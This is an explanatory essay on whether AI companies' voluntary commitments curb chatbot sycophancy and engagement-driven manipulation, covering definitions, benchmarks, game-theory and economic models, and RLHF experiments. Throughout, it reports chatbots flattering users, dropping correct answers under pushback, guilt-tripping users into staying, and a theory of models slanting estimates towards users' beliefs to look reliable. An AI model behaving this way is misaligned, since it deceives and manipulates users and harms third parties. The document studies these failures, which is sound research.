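# Are AI companies' voluntary commitments enough to counter sycophancy and engagement-driven manipulation?

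## What sycophancy, engagement-driven manipulation and voluntary commitments are

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. The model is usually a large language model, which writes the replies in chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and in companion apps, which are chatbots for ongoing friendship, romance or role-play. People bring their health worries, quarrels and business plans to these products, so honest replies matter.

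Many researchers see a commercial problem behind the technical one. Companies compete for users, and users may enjoy flattery. If so, chatbots will continue to flatter people, or keep them talking in other ways, unless companies restrain themselves or a law restrains them. Companies have responded with public promises. Judging whether those promises are enough requires defining "sycophancy" first, because researchers use the word in several ways.

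In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters powerful people to get something out of them. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, collected definitions from five dictionaries and found that insincerity and self-interest were common themes. AI researchers mostly leave out the motive and judge whether a chatbot is sycophantic by what it writes. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, a review of 70 papers combined with a survey of experts, explain that this is because researchers can't directly observe a model's intent in most experiments.

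### Factual and social sycophancy

Suppose a user asks a chatbot at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest, and it correctly answers about 70 °C. The user objects that water boils at 100 °C everywhere, and the chatbot replies, "You're right, I apologise. It boils at 100 °C." This is factual sycophancy, and anyone can detect it by checking a reference book.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, define sycophantic agreement as a model agreeing with a user's false claim even though it gives the true answer when asked neutrally. This excludes cases where the model doesn't know the answer. The researchers treat praise as a separate behaviour from agreement, and they could increase or decrease either one inside a model independently of the other.

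For questions that can only be answered with an estimate, *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) compares the model's reply with the model's own best estimate. The reply is sycophantic if it is closer than that estimate to what the user already believes. In the paper's notation, this means |*r(t)*| < |*t*|, where *t* is the distance from the user's belief to the estimate and *r(t)* is the distance from the user's belief to the reply. Suppose a homeowner expects a renovation to cost $20,000 and the evidence leads the model to estimate $35,000. A reply of $25,000 is sycophantic, even though it tells the homeowner to expect a higher bill.

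Social sycophancy is excessive affirmation of a user's actions, views or self-image, where there may be no fact to check the answer against. For example, a mother tells a chatbot that she read her teenage daughter's diary, that the girl has stopped speaking to her, and that this seems an overreaction. The chatbot replies, "You acted out of love, and any caring parent would have done the same." No reference book contradicts this, but a sensible friend would probably still have brought up the daughter's privacy.

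*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of sycophancy on the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of face, the self-image a person tries to keep up in front of others. A chatbot can protect a user's face by affirming it, such as by validating their feelings or endorsing their conduct. It can also avoid challenging the user by hedging, suggesting ways of coping when the situation calls for action, or accepting a doubtful premise. In one example from the paper's data, a longboarder wanted to become more fearless after some bad falls and near-misses with cars. OpenAI's GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence, while a human adviser answered that fear was a good ally.

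When there is no correct answer to measure against, researchers need another baseline for what counts as "excessive". Cheng and colleagues used human advisers, who accepted the user's framing in 60% of their replies. Eight models from early 2025 or before accepted it in 90%, so the excess is 30 percentage points. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, instead compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that laid out several perspectives without taking sides. Both baselines are defensible, but a chatbot could pass by one and fail by the other. The human baseline also has a possible weakness, since strangers giving advice online may be blunter than anyone would want a chatbot to be.

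Rehani and colleagues had 877 people read conversations and rate the chatbot in them. Perceived sycophancy split into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement about the conversation. Readers thought worse of obsequious chatbots and better of excited ones. They also tended to see the chatbots they found sycophantic as empathetic, so developers may have trouble reducing sycophancy without also reducing warmth.

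### Where experts disagree

Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers, who rated 24 descriptions of chatbot behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). In the same survey, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. That figure is probably a little high, because the team recruited people who had published on sycophancy or a related subject, and few people research a problem they consider trivial. Of the respondents, 47 had written papers in the review, and only about a tenth worked in industry.

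The same experts parted ways once they had concrete behaviours in front of them. A selection of the average ratings:

| Behaviour | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Drops a correct position for an incorrect one when the user pushes back | 2.13 |
| Praises the user without warrant | 1.74 |
| Affirms the user's feelings whether or not that is appropriate | 1.40 |
| Adopts the user's reading of a subjective matter and offers no other | 1.11 |
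| Leaves out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings | 0.39 |
| Uses deferential language | 0.21 |
| Expresses excitement about engaging with the user | −0.16 |

These averages conceal a good deal of scatter. The ranking of the 24 behaviours by the whole group was very stable, with a reliability of .96 where 1 is perfect. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was .18, which means that one expert's view of a given behaviour is a poor guide to the next expert's. Some of the disagreement has a shape. When a chatbot sides with a user's opinions, experts called it sycophantic whether it did so openly or by slanting what it included. When it caters to the user as a person, they mostly reserved the word for open flattery, and gave near-neutral ratings to softened criticism and a deferential tone. (This contrast lost statistical significance when the team recoded all negative ratings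 as zero, so it is the less sturdy of the survey's findings.)

Ye and colleagues point to two published tests that gave opposite results for Google's Gemini. It ranked as the most sycophantic model on a test of whether models give in to factual rebuttals, and as the least sycophantic on Cheng and colleagues' test of social sycophancy. Both results can be right because the tests measure different behaviours. Readers therefore learn little from a company's announcement that its new model is "less sycophantic" unless the company specifies which behaviour it measured.

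### Engagement, and manipulation for its sake

Engagement is how much people use a product. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) measured engagement with Ash, a mental health chatbot, by counting each user's active days, sessions, messages and minutes over four weeks. The study capped each session at 120 minutes so that an app left open but unused would not be recorded as a long conversation. It then examined whether these counts were associated with outcomes such as sleep quality and satisfaction with life. The counts alone cannot show whether users benefit, since a person may come back every day because the chatbot helps or because it makes leaving unpleasant.

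Engagement-driven manipulation is chatbot behaviour that raises usage by exploiting a user's emotions or weaknesses instead of by being useful. It often overlaps with sycophancy, but either can occur alone. A writing assistant that calls every draft superb but doesn't try to prolong the session is only sycophantic. A companion app that answers "goodnight" with "You're leaving already? I'll be all alone" tries to keep the user talking through guilt, without flattering them.

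De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied such farewells and developed a way to distinguish manipulation from appeal. The extra use may reflect real value to people if they stay because they enjoy the conversation, but "manipulation" fits better if they stay out of guilt, anger or curiosity about something the chatbot has hinted at, and enjoy it no more than before.

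Test designers now separate the behaviours too. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that draws on real conversations with ChatGPT, scores deference, flattery and "engagement hooks" as distinct faults, because a reply without flattery can still serve mainly to extend use. In an older benchmark, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a low score for sycophancy did not guarantee a low score for what the team called user retention. Across 14 models, the team found sycophancy in 13% of the relevant conversations and user retention in 77%. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus the figures were 1% and 84%. The team wrote its prompts to provoke each behaviour and counted attempts to befriend the user as retention, so ordinary users would not have met these rates. The models are also long out of date.

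Sycophancy and engagement-driven manipulation can overlap in long conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Messages in which the chatbot ascribed grand significance, which is similar to flattery, also predicted longer conversations. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed may both elicit such messages and stay longer.

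### From training to release

A chatbot starts as a model that has learned to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's responses and training makes higher-rated ones more likely. These scores are called reward signals. Developers combine several, and the weight they give each one shapes how the finished model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an over-flattering ChatGPT update that April, lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things its reward signals reflect.

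Before release, staff run the candidate model through prepared questions, specialists spend time talking to it, and the company checks it for dangerous answers. Some of these checks are launch-blocking tests, which the model must pass to be released, while others only inform the decision. At the time of the April 2025 update, OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The last step is usually an A/B test, in which the company gives randomly chosen users different versions of the product and compares their reactions. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

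Users' approval can thus shape a model at two points, as a reward signal during training and as a criterion for judging the finished candidate. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, argues that a company which keeps choosing the versions that do well in A/B tests will end up selecting for models that retain users, even if nobody sets out to train for that. The strength of the effect depends on how much weight the company gives usage relative to everything else it considers.

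### Voluntary commitments, and what "enough" would mean

A voluntary commitment is a public promise a company makes about its conduct without being legally required to. Outsiders can check some of the four main kinds far more easily than others.

Companies sometimes make joint pledges to governments, as seven AI companies did to the White House in July 2023. These pledges tend to be general because several rivals have to agree on the text.

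They also publish behaviour specifications, documents on how their models should act. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both reject sycophancy by name. Anyone can compare a specification with the model's replies. But a specification only describes an aim, and OpenAI conceded in 2025 that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own" without strong tests behind them.

Promises about testing and release concern what happens inside the company. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with model behaviour, even when A/B test results look good. Nearly three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, concluded that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had taken the corrective steps it had announced.

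Lastly, a company can make promises about product features or advertising, such as break reminders, limits on teenagers' accounts, or a rule that advertisers may not influence answers. Users can see some of these for themselves, but researchers cannot observe them in most tests, which access the model through an API, a programming interface that bypasses the consumer app. Huang and colleagues left notifications and time limits out of their benchmark because they cannot be detected from a single reply.

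Whether voluntary commitments are enough depends on three questions. One is whether any of them covers the behaviour that does the harm. A promise not to flatter users, for example, doesn't stop a chatbot from making them feel guilty for ending a conversation. Ye and colleagues compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents with their own classification of sycophancy and found that neither company's documents clearly address its subtle forms, such as selective framing or leaving out the other side of an argument.

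Another is whether the company keeps the promise, which for a testing commitment means running the test and acting on a bad result.

The last is whether the product gets better, and stays better even when that reduces usage. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update, so good wording is not enough. A company can also keep its promise to the letter without fixing the problem, if it tests for wrong answers under pushback and the flattery takes the form of praise. The clearest test of a commitment comes when a company must choose between two candidate models and the more honest one loses users in the A/B test. If the company keeps its promise only when the honest model also wins, the promise adds nothing to what competition would have produced. How often companies face that choice depends on how much users reward flattery.

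## Economic theory: when competition rewards flattery and when it rewards accuracy

The commercial argument about sycophancy has four premises. First, users reward flattery in the moment by rating it well and coming back. Second, companies earn more when people use their products more. Third, the harm appears later or falls on someone other than the user. Fourth, a company that limits flattery while its rivals don't will lose users to them. If all four are true, no company can afford to be the only one that stops, and companies will break their promises when keeping them becomes expensive.

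Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, makes a version of this argument in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in *Science*. Perry was responding to an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in the same journal, in which participants trusted and preferred flattering chatbots even though the flattery distorted their judgment. In a passage quoted in Neuroscience News' *How AI “Sycophancy” Warps Human Judgment*, Perry writes that solutions "are unlikely to arise organically from current market incentives". Perry thinks companies could train chatbots to promote users' long-term development, but that this aim doesn't fit naturally with engagement metrics. Perry also told Scientific American, for *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, that sycophantic comments make people feel good, a simple version of the first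 premise.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues also write, in an extract on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), that market forces alone probably won't reduce the harm. They call for "accountability frameworks" that treat sycophancy as a distinct and so far unregulated kind of harm. The security expert Bruce Schneier puts more of the blame on the companies, arguing in *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) that their for-profit decisions, rather than anything about the technology, make chatbots sycophantic. He fears a repeat of the failure to regulate social media.

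Many users suspect that AI companies deliberately use flattery to keep them engaged. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) records this view, along with users who blamed the training process or themselves. Users can't see inside a company, so their suspicions are weak evidence of its motives.

The premise about harm is easy to overlook because the user often seems satisfied. Someone who gave a thumbs-up to a chatbot's praise of a weak business plan may discover the weakness a year later. The mother who read her daughter's diary may never realize that the chatbot gave her bad advice. Much of the harm falls on her daughter, who didn't choose the chatbot and can't switch to a better one. Economists call this kind of harm to a third party an externality.

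### Two companies choosing how much to flatter

Suppose two companies have 10 million users each and earn $10 a year from every user. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Each company chooses a low or a high level of flattery. High flattery makes people use a chatbot more, which raises earnings to $11 per user. If only one company flatters, it also attracts 3 million of its rival's users. The companies then earn, in millions of dollars a year:

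| | B chooses low flattery | B chooses high flattery |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses low flattery | A 100, B 100 | A 70, B 143 |
| A chooses high flattery | A 143, B 70 | A 110, B 110 |

Company A earns more by flattering users, whether or not Company B does. If B holds back, A earns $143 million a year by flattering and $100 million by holding back. If B flatters, A earns $110 million by flattering and $70 million by holding back. The same is true for B, so both flatter. If A alone then keeps a promise to stop, it loses $40 million a year.

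These companies earn more when both flatter than when both hold back, unlike the players in a textbook prisoner's dilemma, who would both prefer to hold back together. Suppose high flattery does $5 of harm a year per user, either to the user or to the people around them. When both companies flatter, they gain a combined $20 million and everyone else loses $100 million. A joint pledge to hold back would benefit the public, but the companies would have no financial reason to make one, and either could gain $43 million by secretly breaking it.

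Liability changes the result only if it is large enough. The table below shows what happens if a flattering company must pay compensation for each of its users, and what happens if users notice flattery and leave.

| Change to the example | Both low | Only one flatters | Both high | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 each | flatterer 143, rival 70 | 110 each | Flattering |
| Flatterers pay $2.50 per user | 100 each | flatterer 110.5, rival 70 | 85 each | Flattering |
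| Flatterers pay $3.50 per user | 100 each | flatterer 97.5, rival 70 | 75 each | Doing what the rival does |
| Flatterers pay $5 per user | 100 each | flatterer 78, rival 70 | 60 each | Holding back |
| 5 million users leave a lone flatterer for its rival | 100 each | flatterer 88, rival 120 | 110 each | Holding back |

Making companies pay for half the harm lowers their profits but doesn't stop the flattery, while making them pay for all of it does. If they pay $3.50, each company does best by matching the other, so both could get stuck flattering or both could hold back. Voluntary commitments are most useful in this case, because neither company gains by breaking its promise if it believes the other will keep its own. Promises and legal pressure together can therefore stop the flattery even when neither would be enough alone.

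The last row depends on users noticing flattery. Some do, and *User Detection and Response Patterns* describes people who stopped using AI for emotional matters because of it. But when someone stops using chatbots altogether, the company that flattered them loses a user and no honest competitor gains one. Many users won't notice the flattery, particularly when it comes in measured, neutral-sounding language.

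Journalists and outside testers can spot problems on users' behalf. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models a market in which developers decide whether to pay the extra cost of safety, and users decide whether to adopt their products. Media outlets that investigate can tell users which developers are safe, while those that don't give random recommendations. Reputation can therefore discipline companies only if someone pays to investigate them.

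### How a well-meaning company can still fail its users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a company that wants only to make its users happy, whereas the companies above care only about profit. This company can still serve its users badly, because it can observe only what they do. The model is about feeds of posts and videos, but it applies to chatbots if each reply counts as an item.

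Kleinberg and colleagues compare the company to a party host who sees a guest absent-mindedly eat a whole bowl of potato chips, concludes that the guest loves them, and refills the bowl. The guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the guest had eaten a bowl of salad instead, the same conclusion would probably have been right.

In the model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the current item, and a considered self, which looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's wishes as what the user really wants. Four quantities matter:

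- *v* is the average value of an item while the considered self is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the considered self wants to continue.
- *p* is the probability that an item grips the impulsive self, so that the user continues automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. While the considered self is interested, the user gains *v* − *W* per item, for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items. After that, the impulsive self may keep the session going for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) more items, each of which costs the user *W* in lost time. Adding the phases together gives:

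expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected benefit is negative, the considered self doesn't open the app at all. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Session length | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
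| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| As moreish as users will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Sessions last 10 items in both the second and the fourth rows, but users benefit greatly in one and not at all in the other. A company that sees only session length can't tell the two cases apart. If it keeps making the content more moreish, engagement will rise steadily until users suddenly quit.

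Some moreishness can be good for users. A warm tone, for example, might make a chatbot both harder to leave and more pleasant to talk to. Suppose *v* rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*, and *q* stays at 0.8. The user's benefit then peaks at 6, when *p* is 0.5. But session length continues to rise until *p* is about 0.9, by which point the benefit has fallen to zero. If a company kept making its chatbot warmer, the user's benefit would rise at first and then fall, but the company couldn't tell from its usage data when to stop.

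Competition from a better product can limit the damage. If the alternative improves, so that *W* rises from 1 to 1.5, the highest level of moreishness users will tolerate in the fourth row falls from 0.83 to about 0.63. This protection depends on users correctly judging whether an app is worth opening, which is an assumption of the model. Users who misjudge this can end up worse off than if they had never used the app.

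Sincere voluntary commitments aren't enough, because a company can honestly promise to put users first and still choose the version that is worse for them in an A/B test. Chatbot companies also collect ratings and side-by-side preferences, but people usually give these in the moment too. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest supplementing behavioural data with even small amounts of other evidence. For instance, a chatbot company could ask people a month later whether they were glad they had followed its advice.

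### How wanting to look reliable can lead to flattery

Cheng and Reshidi show that a company might have a reason to make its model sycophantic even if it gains nothing directly from agreement. In their theory, a company advertises how reliable its model is, perhaps with its score on graduate-level mathematics. A user with a tax question doesn't know whether the model is equally reliable on tax, so they use the answer both to learn about tax and to judge the model's quality. The company wants them to conclude that the model is as good as advertised, because users abandon assistants they find unreliable.

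A good estimate combines new evidence with earlier beliefs, and should stay closer to those beliefs when the evidence is weaker. In the theory, an honest estimate equals the user's belief plus *β* times the distance from that belief to the model's evidence, where *β* is between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more reliable model. Reliable models therefore tend to give answers that differ more from users' beliefs. When a less reliable model answers honestly, its answers stay close to what users expect, which reveals that it is less reliable.

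The company chooses a rule in advance, through training, that turns the model's best estimate into its reply. As before, *t* and *r(t)* are the distances from the user's belief to that estimate and to the reply. The company chooses the rule that minimises a loss with three parts, averaged over the questions users ask:

loss = *D* + *D*₀ × average of *α* + (1/2*v*) × average of *α*(*r(t)* − *t*)²

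- *D* measures how different the overall pattern of replies looks from that of a model as good as advertised. The company bears this loss even if users never check anything.
- *α* is the probability that the user checks a reply, and *D*₀ is the average damage a check does to the reputation of the less reliable model when it answers honestly. Even its honest answers tend to be further from the truth than those of the advertised model.
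- The last part is the extra damage when a check exposes a distorted reply. It grows with the square of the distortion. Here *v* is the uncertainty that a model as good as advertised would still have about the answer.

Suppose first that users check every answer with the same probability. The second part of the loss is then the same whatever the company does, so only the other two parts matter. Cheng and Reshidi prove that the company should exaggerate, multiplying every distance from the user's belief by a number *k* greater than 1. A small exaggeration always benefits the company because it makes the model look noticeably more like the advertised one and adds only slightly to the damage from checks.

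In the paper's numerical example, *β* is 0.3 for the actual model and 0.97 for the advertised one. The best *k* is then about 1.80 if users never check, 1.19 if they check a quarter of answers, and 1.06 if they check everything. For the homeowner who expects a renovation to cost $20,000 when the model's best estimate is $35,000, the replies would be about $47,000, $37,900 and $35,900. Cheng and Reshidi stress that more checking never makes the company perfectly honest, but in this example, checking every answer brings it close.

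In an earlier model by Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), sources conform to their audience's beliefs to look reliable. They choose between two possible answers, one of which the audience already considers more likely. A poor source contradicts the audience more often than a perfect one does, so agreement is a sign of quality. When answers are estimates on a scale, a bold estimate is the sign of quality instead.

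But people rarely check every answer equally. A homeowner who expects to pay $20,000 and hears $22,000 may go ahead, while one who hears $35,000 will probably get another quote. The company can therefore avoid damaging checks by moving replies closer to what users already believe. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, avoiding those checks benefits the company more than looking bold does, and the model becomes sycophantic on at least some questions.

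Cheng and Reshidi give an example in which the chance of a check rises from zero for a completely expected answer to a quarter for a very surprising one. Under the best rule, the model is sycophantic when its estimate is fairly close to the user's belief, which happens about 85% of the time, and exaggerates otherwise. Higher advertised reliability makes sycophancy more common, because each check then reveals a bigger disappointment. The sycophancy fades as the model's reliability on the user's topic approaches the advertised level.

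A company could therefore stop rewarding agreement in training and still have a reason to make its model agree. A promise about how the model answers would be stronger than one about training rewards. The company could commit to asking its model the same question while varying the user's stated beliefs, and to fixing the model if its answers changed. Advertising reliability separately for each topic might also help, since the incentive comes from the gap between what the company advertises and what the model can do.

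Cheng and Reshidi offer a theory and don't test whether any company behaves this way. They assume that the company chooses its rule deliberately and that users know the rule, neither of which describes real products well. The same pattern could arise by accident, though. If users complain mostly about mistakes that surprised them, a company that trains on complaints will train its model to avoid those mistakes more than unsurprising ones. The theory also explains little about social sycophancy, where there may be no fact for the user to check.

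### How chatbots earn money, and what that rewards

The strength of all these incentives depends on how companies get paid. OpenAI has four main sources of revenue: advertising, consumer subscriptions, business services, and a pay-per-use API. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertising supports a free version of ChatGPT and helps keep it available to more than a billion weekly users.

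OpenAI introduced adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. Advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year in August. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the annual rate had reached $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The last figure may be a holiday peak. Even at that rate, advertising would bring in less than a tenth of the total revenue OpenAI has projected for 2026, which is about $35 billion.

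Still, advertising can let an extra hour of free conversation cover its own computing costs. Without adverts, that hour earns the company nothing unless the user later subscribes. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that the system infers what users intend from several turns of conversation and auctions the advertising space. Longer conversations may therefore reveal more about what a user might buy, as well as leaving more room for adverts.

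Some kinds of engagement are worth more to advertisers than others. Advertisers want to reach people who are about to buy something, so someone choosing accounting software is probably worth more to them than someone chatting out of loneliness. A chatbot that recommends bad software may also lose the people who use it to shop. OpenAI has promised to keep adverts separate from answers, but a chatbot can keep people talking without mentioning a product.

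Under a subscription, a company gains more from renewals than from long chats, because a subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten messages or a thousand, and the thousand cost more to produce. Customers may renew because the chatbot is useful, which rewards accuracy, or because they have become attached to it. Companion apps sell attachment, so charging a subscription does little to discourage them from manipulating users.

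The best argument that the market rewards accuracy comes from business customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and has no plan to sell adverts. It has 11,900 customers that each bring in over $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Such customers can compare products carefully and have money at stake if the answers are wrong. Anthropic lists wrong answers among its business risks in the same filing (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

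Flattery is especially likely to backfire in programming. If a coding assistant praises a faulty program, the program still fails its tests, and the user finds out within minutes. The harm is quick and falls on the customer, so the premise about harm doesn't hold for programming.

Much business work is harder to check. An executive may enjoy hearing that a strategy is brilliant, and nobody will be able to test that for years. Some business customers also use an API to build consumer products, and a company that builds a companion app will want a model that keeps its users talking. Accuracy in one area also doesn't guarantee honesty in another. Vennemeyer and colleagues could change a model's agreement and its praise independently, so a model could learn to be strict about code and still flatter people about their marriages.

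*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) offers a theory in which competition among models that are misaligned in different ways gives users the benefits of a fully aligned model. Finding such a mix of models is easier than making any single model nearly perfect. But the theory requires the models' faults to differ, and chatbots tend to share sycophancy. A person who asks three chatbots about a quarrel gains little if all three take that person's side.

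The evidence so far doesn't suggest that companies are competing to flatter users more and more. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested more than 100 models and found that all of them favoured the user's initial view, but with no significant upward trend since 2024. They suggest that companies may already supply about as much sycophancy as users like. If so, competition would discourage a company from flattering users more than they enjoy, but also from cutting back to the level that serves them best.

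## Training experiments: what models learn from user approval

A model rewarded for users' approval may learn to flatter them, even if no one intends it to. Researchers can test this by varying what they reward in training and comparing the resulting models.

### How ratings become behaviour

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives each reply a score, *r*, so that the scores predict people's choices. The usual formula is:

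probability that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Finally, developers train the chatbot to earn high scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. A number, *β*, sets how strongly the training favours high scores.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives what this process does when a user holds a false belief. Suppose a user insists that water boils at 100 °C everywhere, and the model agrees 30% of the time before training. If 60% of raters prefer a reply that agrees to one that corrects the user, the agreeing reply will score about 0.41 higher. In the simplest case, where all agreeing replies share one score and all corrections share another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^(0.41*β*). The table shows how often the model agrees after training, for this and two other illustrative groups of raters.

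| Raters who prefer the agreeing reply | Before training | *β* = 1 | *β* = 5 | *β* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 30% | 22% | 5% | 1% |

Raters' modest preference for agreement can therefore make the model agree almost always, while a modest preference for corrections nearly eliminates agreement. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it agreed only 0.1% of the time, the 60% preference would still leave it agreeing less than 1% of the time at *β* = 5.

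Real replies vary in quality, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Suppose raters compare one correction with ten agreeing replies. Nine of these each beat the correction with 55% of the vote, but the tenth is absurd, and 99% of raters prefer the correction. The agreeing replies then have a lower average score than the correction, so gentle training reduces agreement. Hard training increases agreement, because the model learns to avoid the absurd reply and use the other nine.

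Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions, generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The replies that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The team then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, a simple substitute for training. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. Training a chatbot on these reward models would therefore make it more honest on most factual questions but more sycophantic on a large minority.

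### What people reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that raters favour agreement. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

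The same team wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and didn't necessarily share the user's mistake, so some of them probably chose sycophantic replies because they found them convincing, not because they felt flattered.

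Using this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly slanted its feedback towards what users wanted to hear and repeated more of their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, agreement with users' mistakes became less common. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be the only cause of sycophancy.

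*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, raises a further problem with the early evidence, which is that users are often right, and agreeing with them is then correct. The team used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far the reply agreed with it. On a test set of 299 replies, the grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

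The team applied the grader to 41,783 examples from HH-RLHF and two other datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
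| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a site for comparing chatbots | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these figures weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter, because many comparisons were ties and much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. That is a fair reading of the averages, but Chatbot Arena's last column deserves more attention. The site's voters favoured agreement most strongly when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the kind of matter the mother who read her daughter's diary was asking about. These voters are real users, so they resemble a chatbot company's customers more closely than paid annotators do.

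A small average preference can also have a large effect. In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, people chose the more agreeable of two replies about 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the first row of the earlier table. A model trained on these choices might learn to agree in general, including when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the data, so they can't say how strongly it would learn this.

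### AI judges and user profiles

Developers can replace human raters with an AI judge that scores replies against written criteria. Shapira and colleagues suggest this may avoid inheriting raters' biases, but the criteria can reintroduce the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write criteria for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

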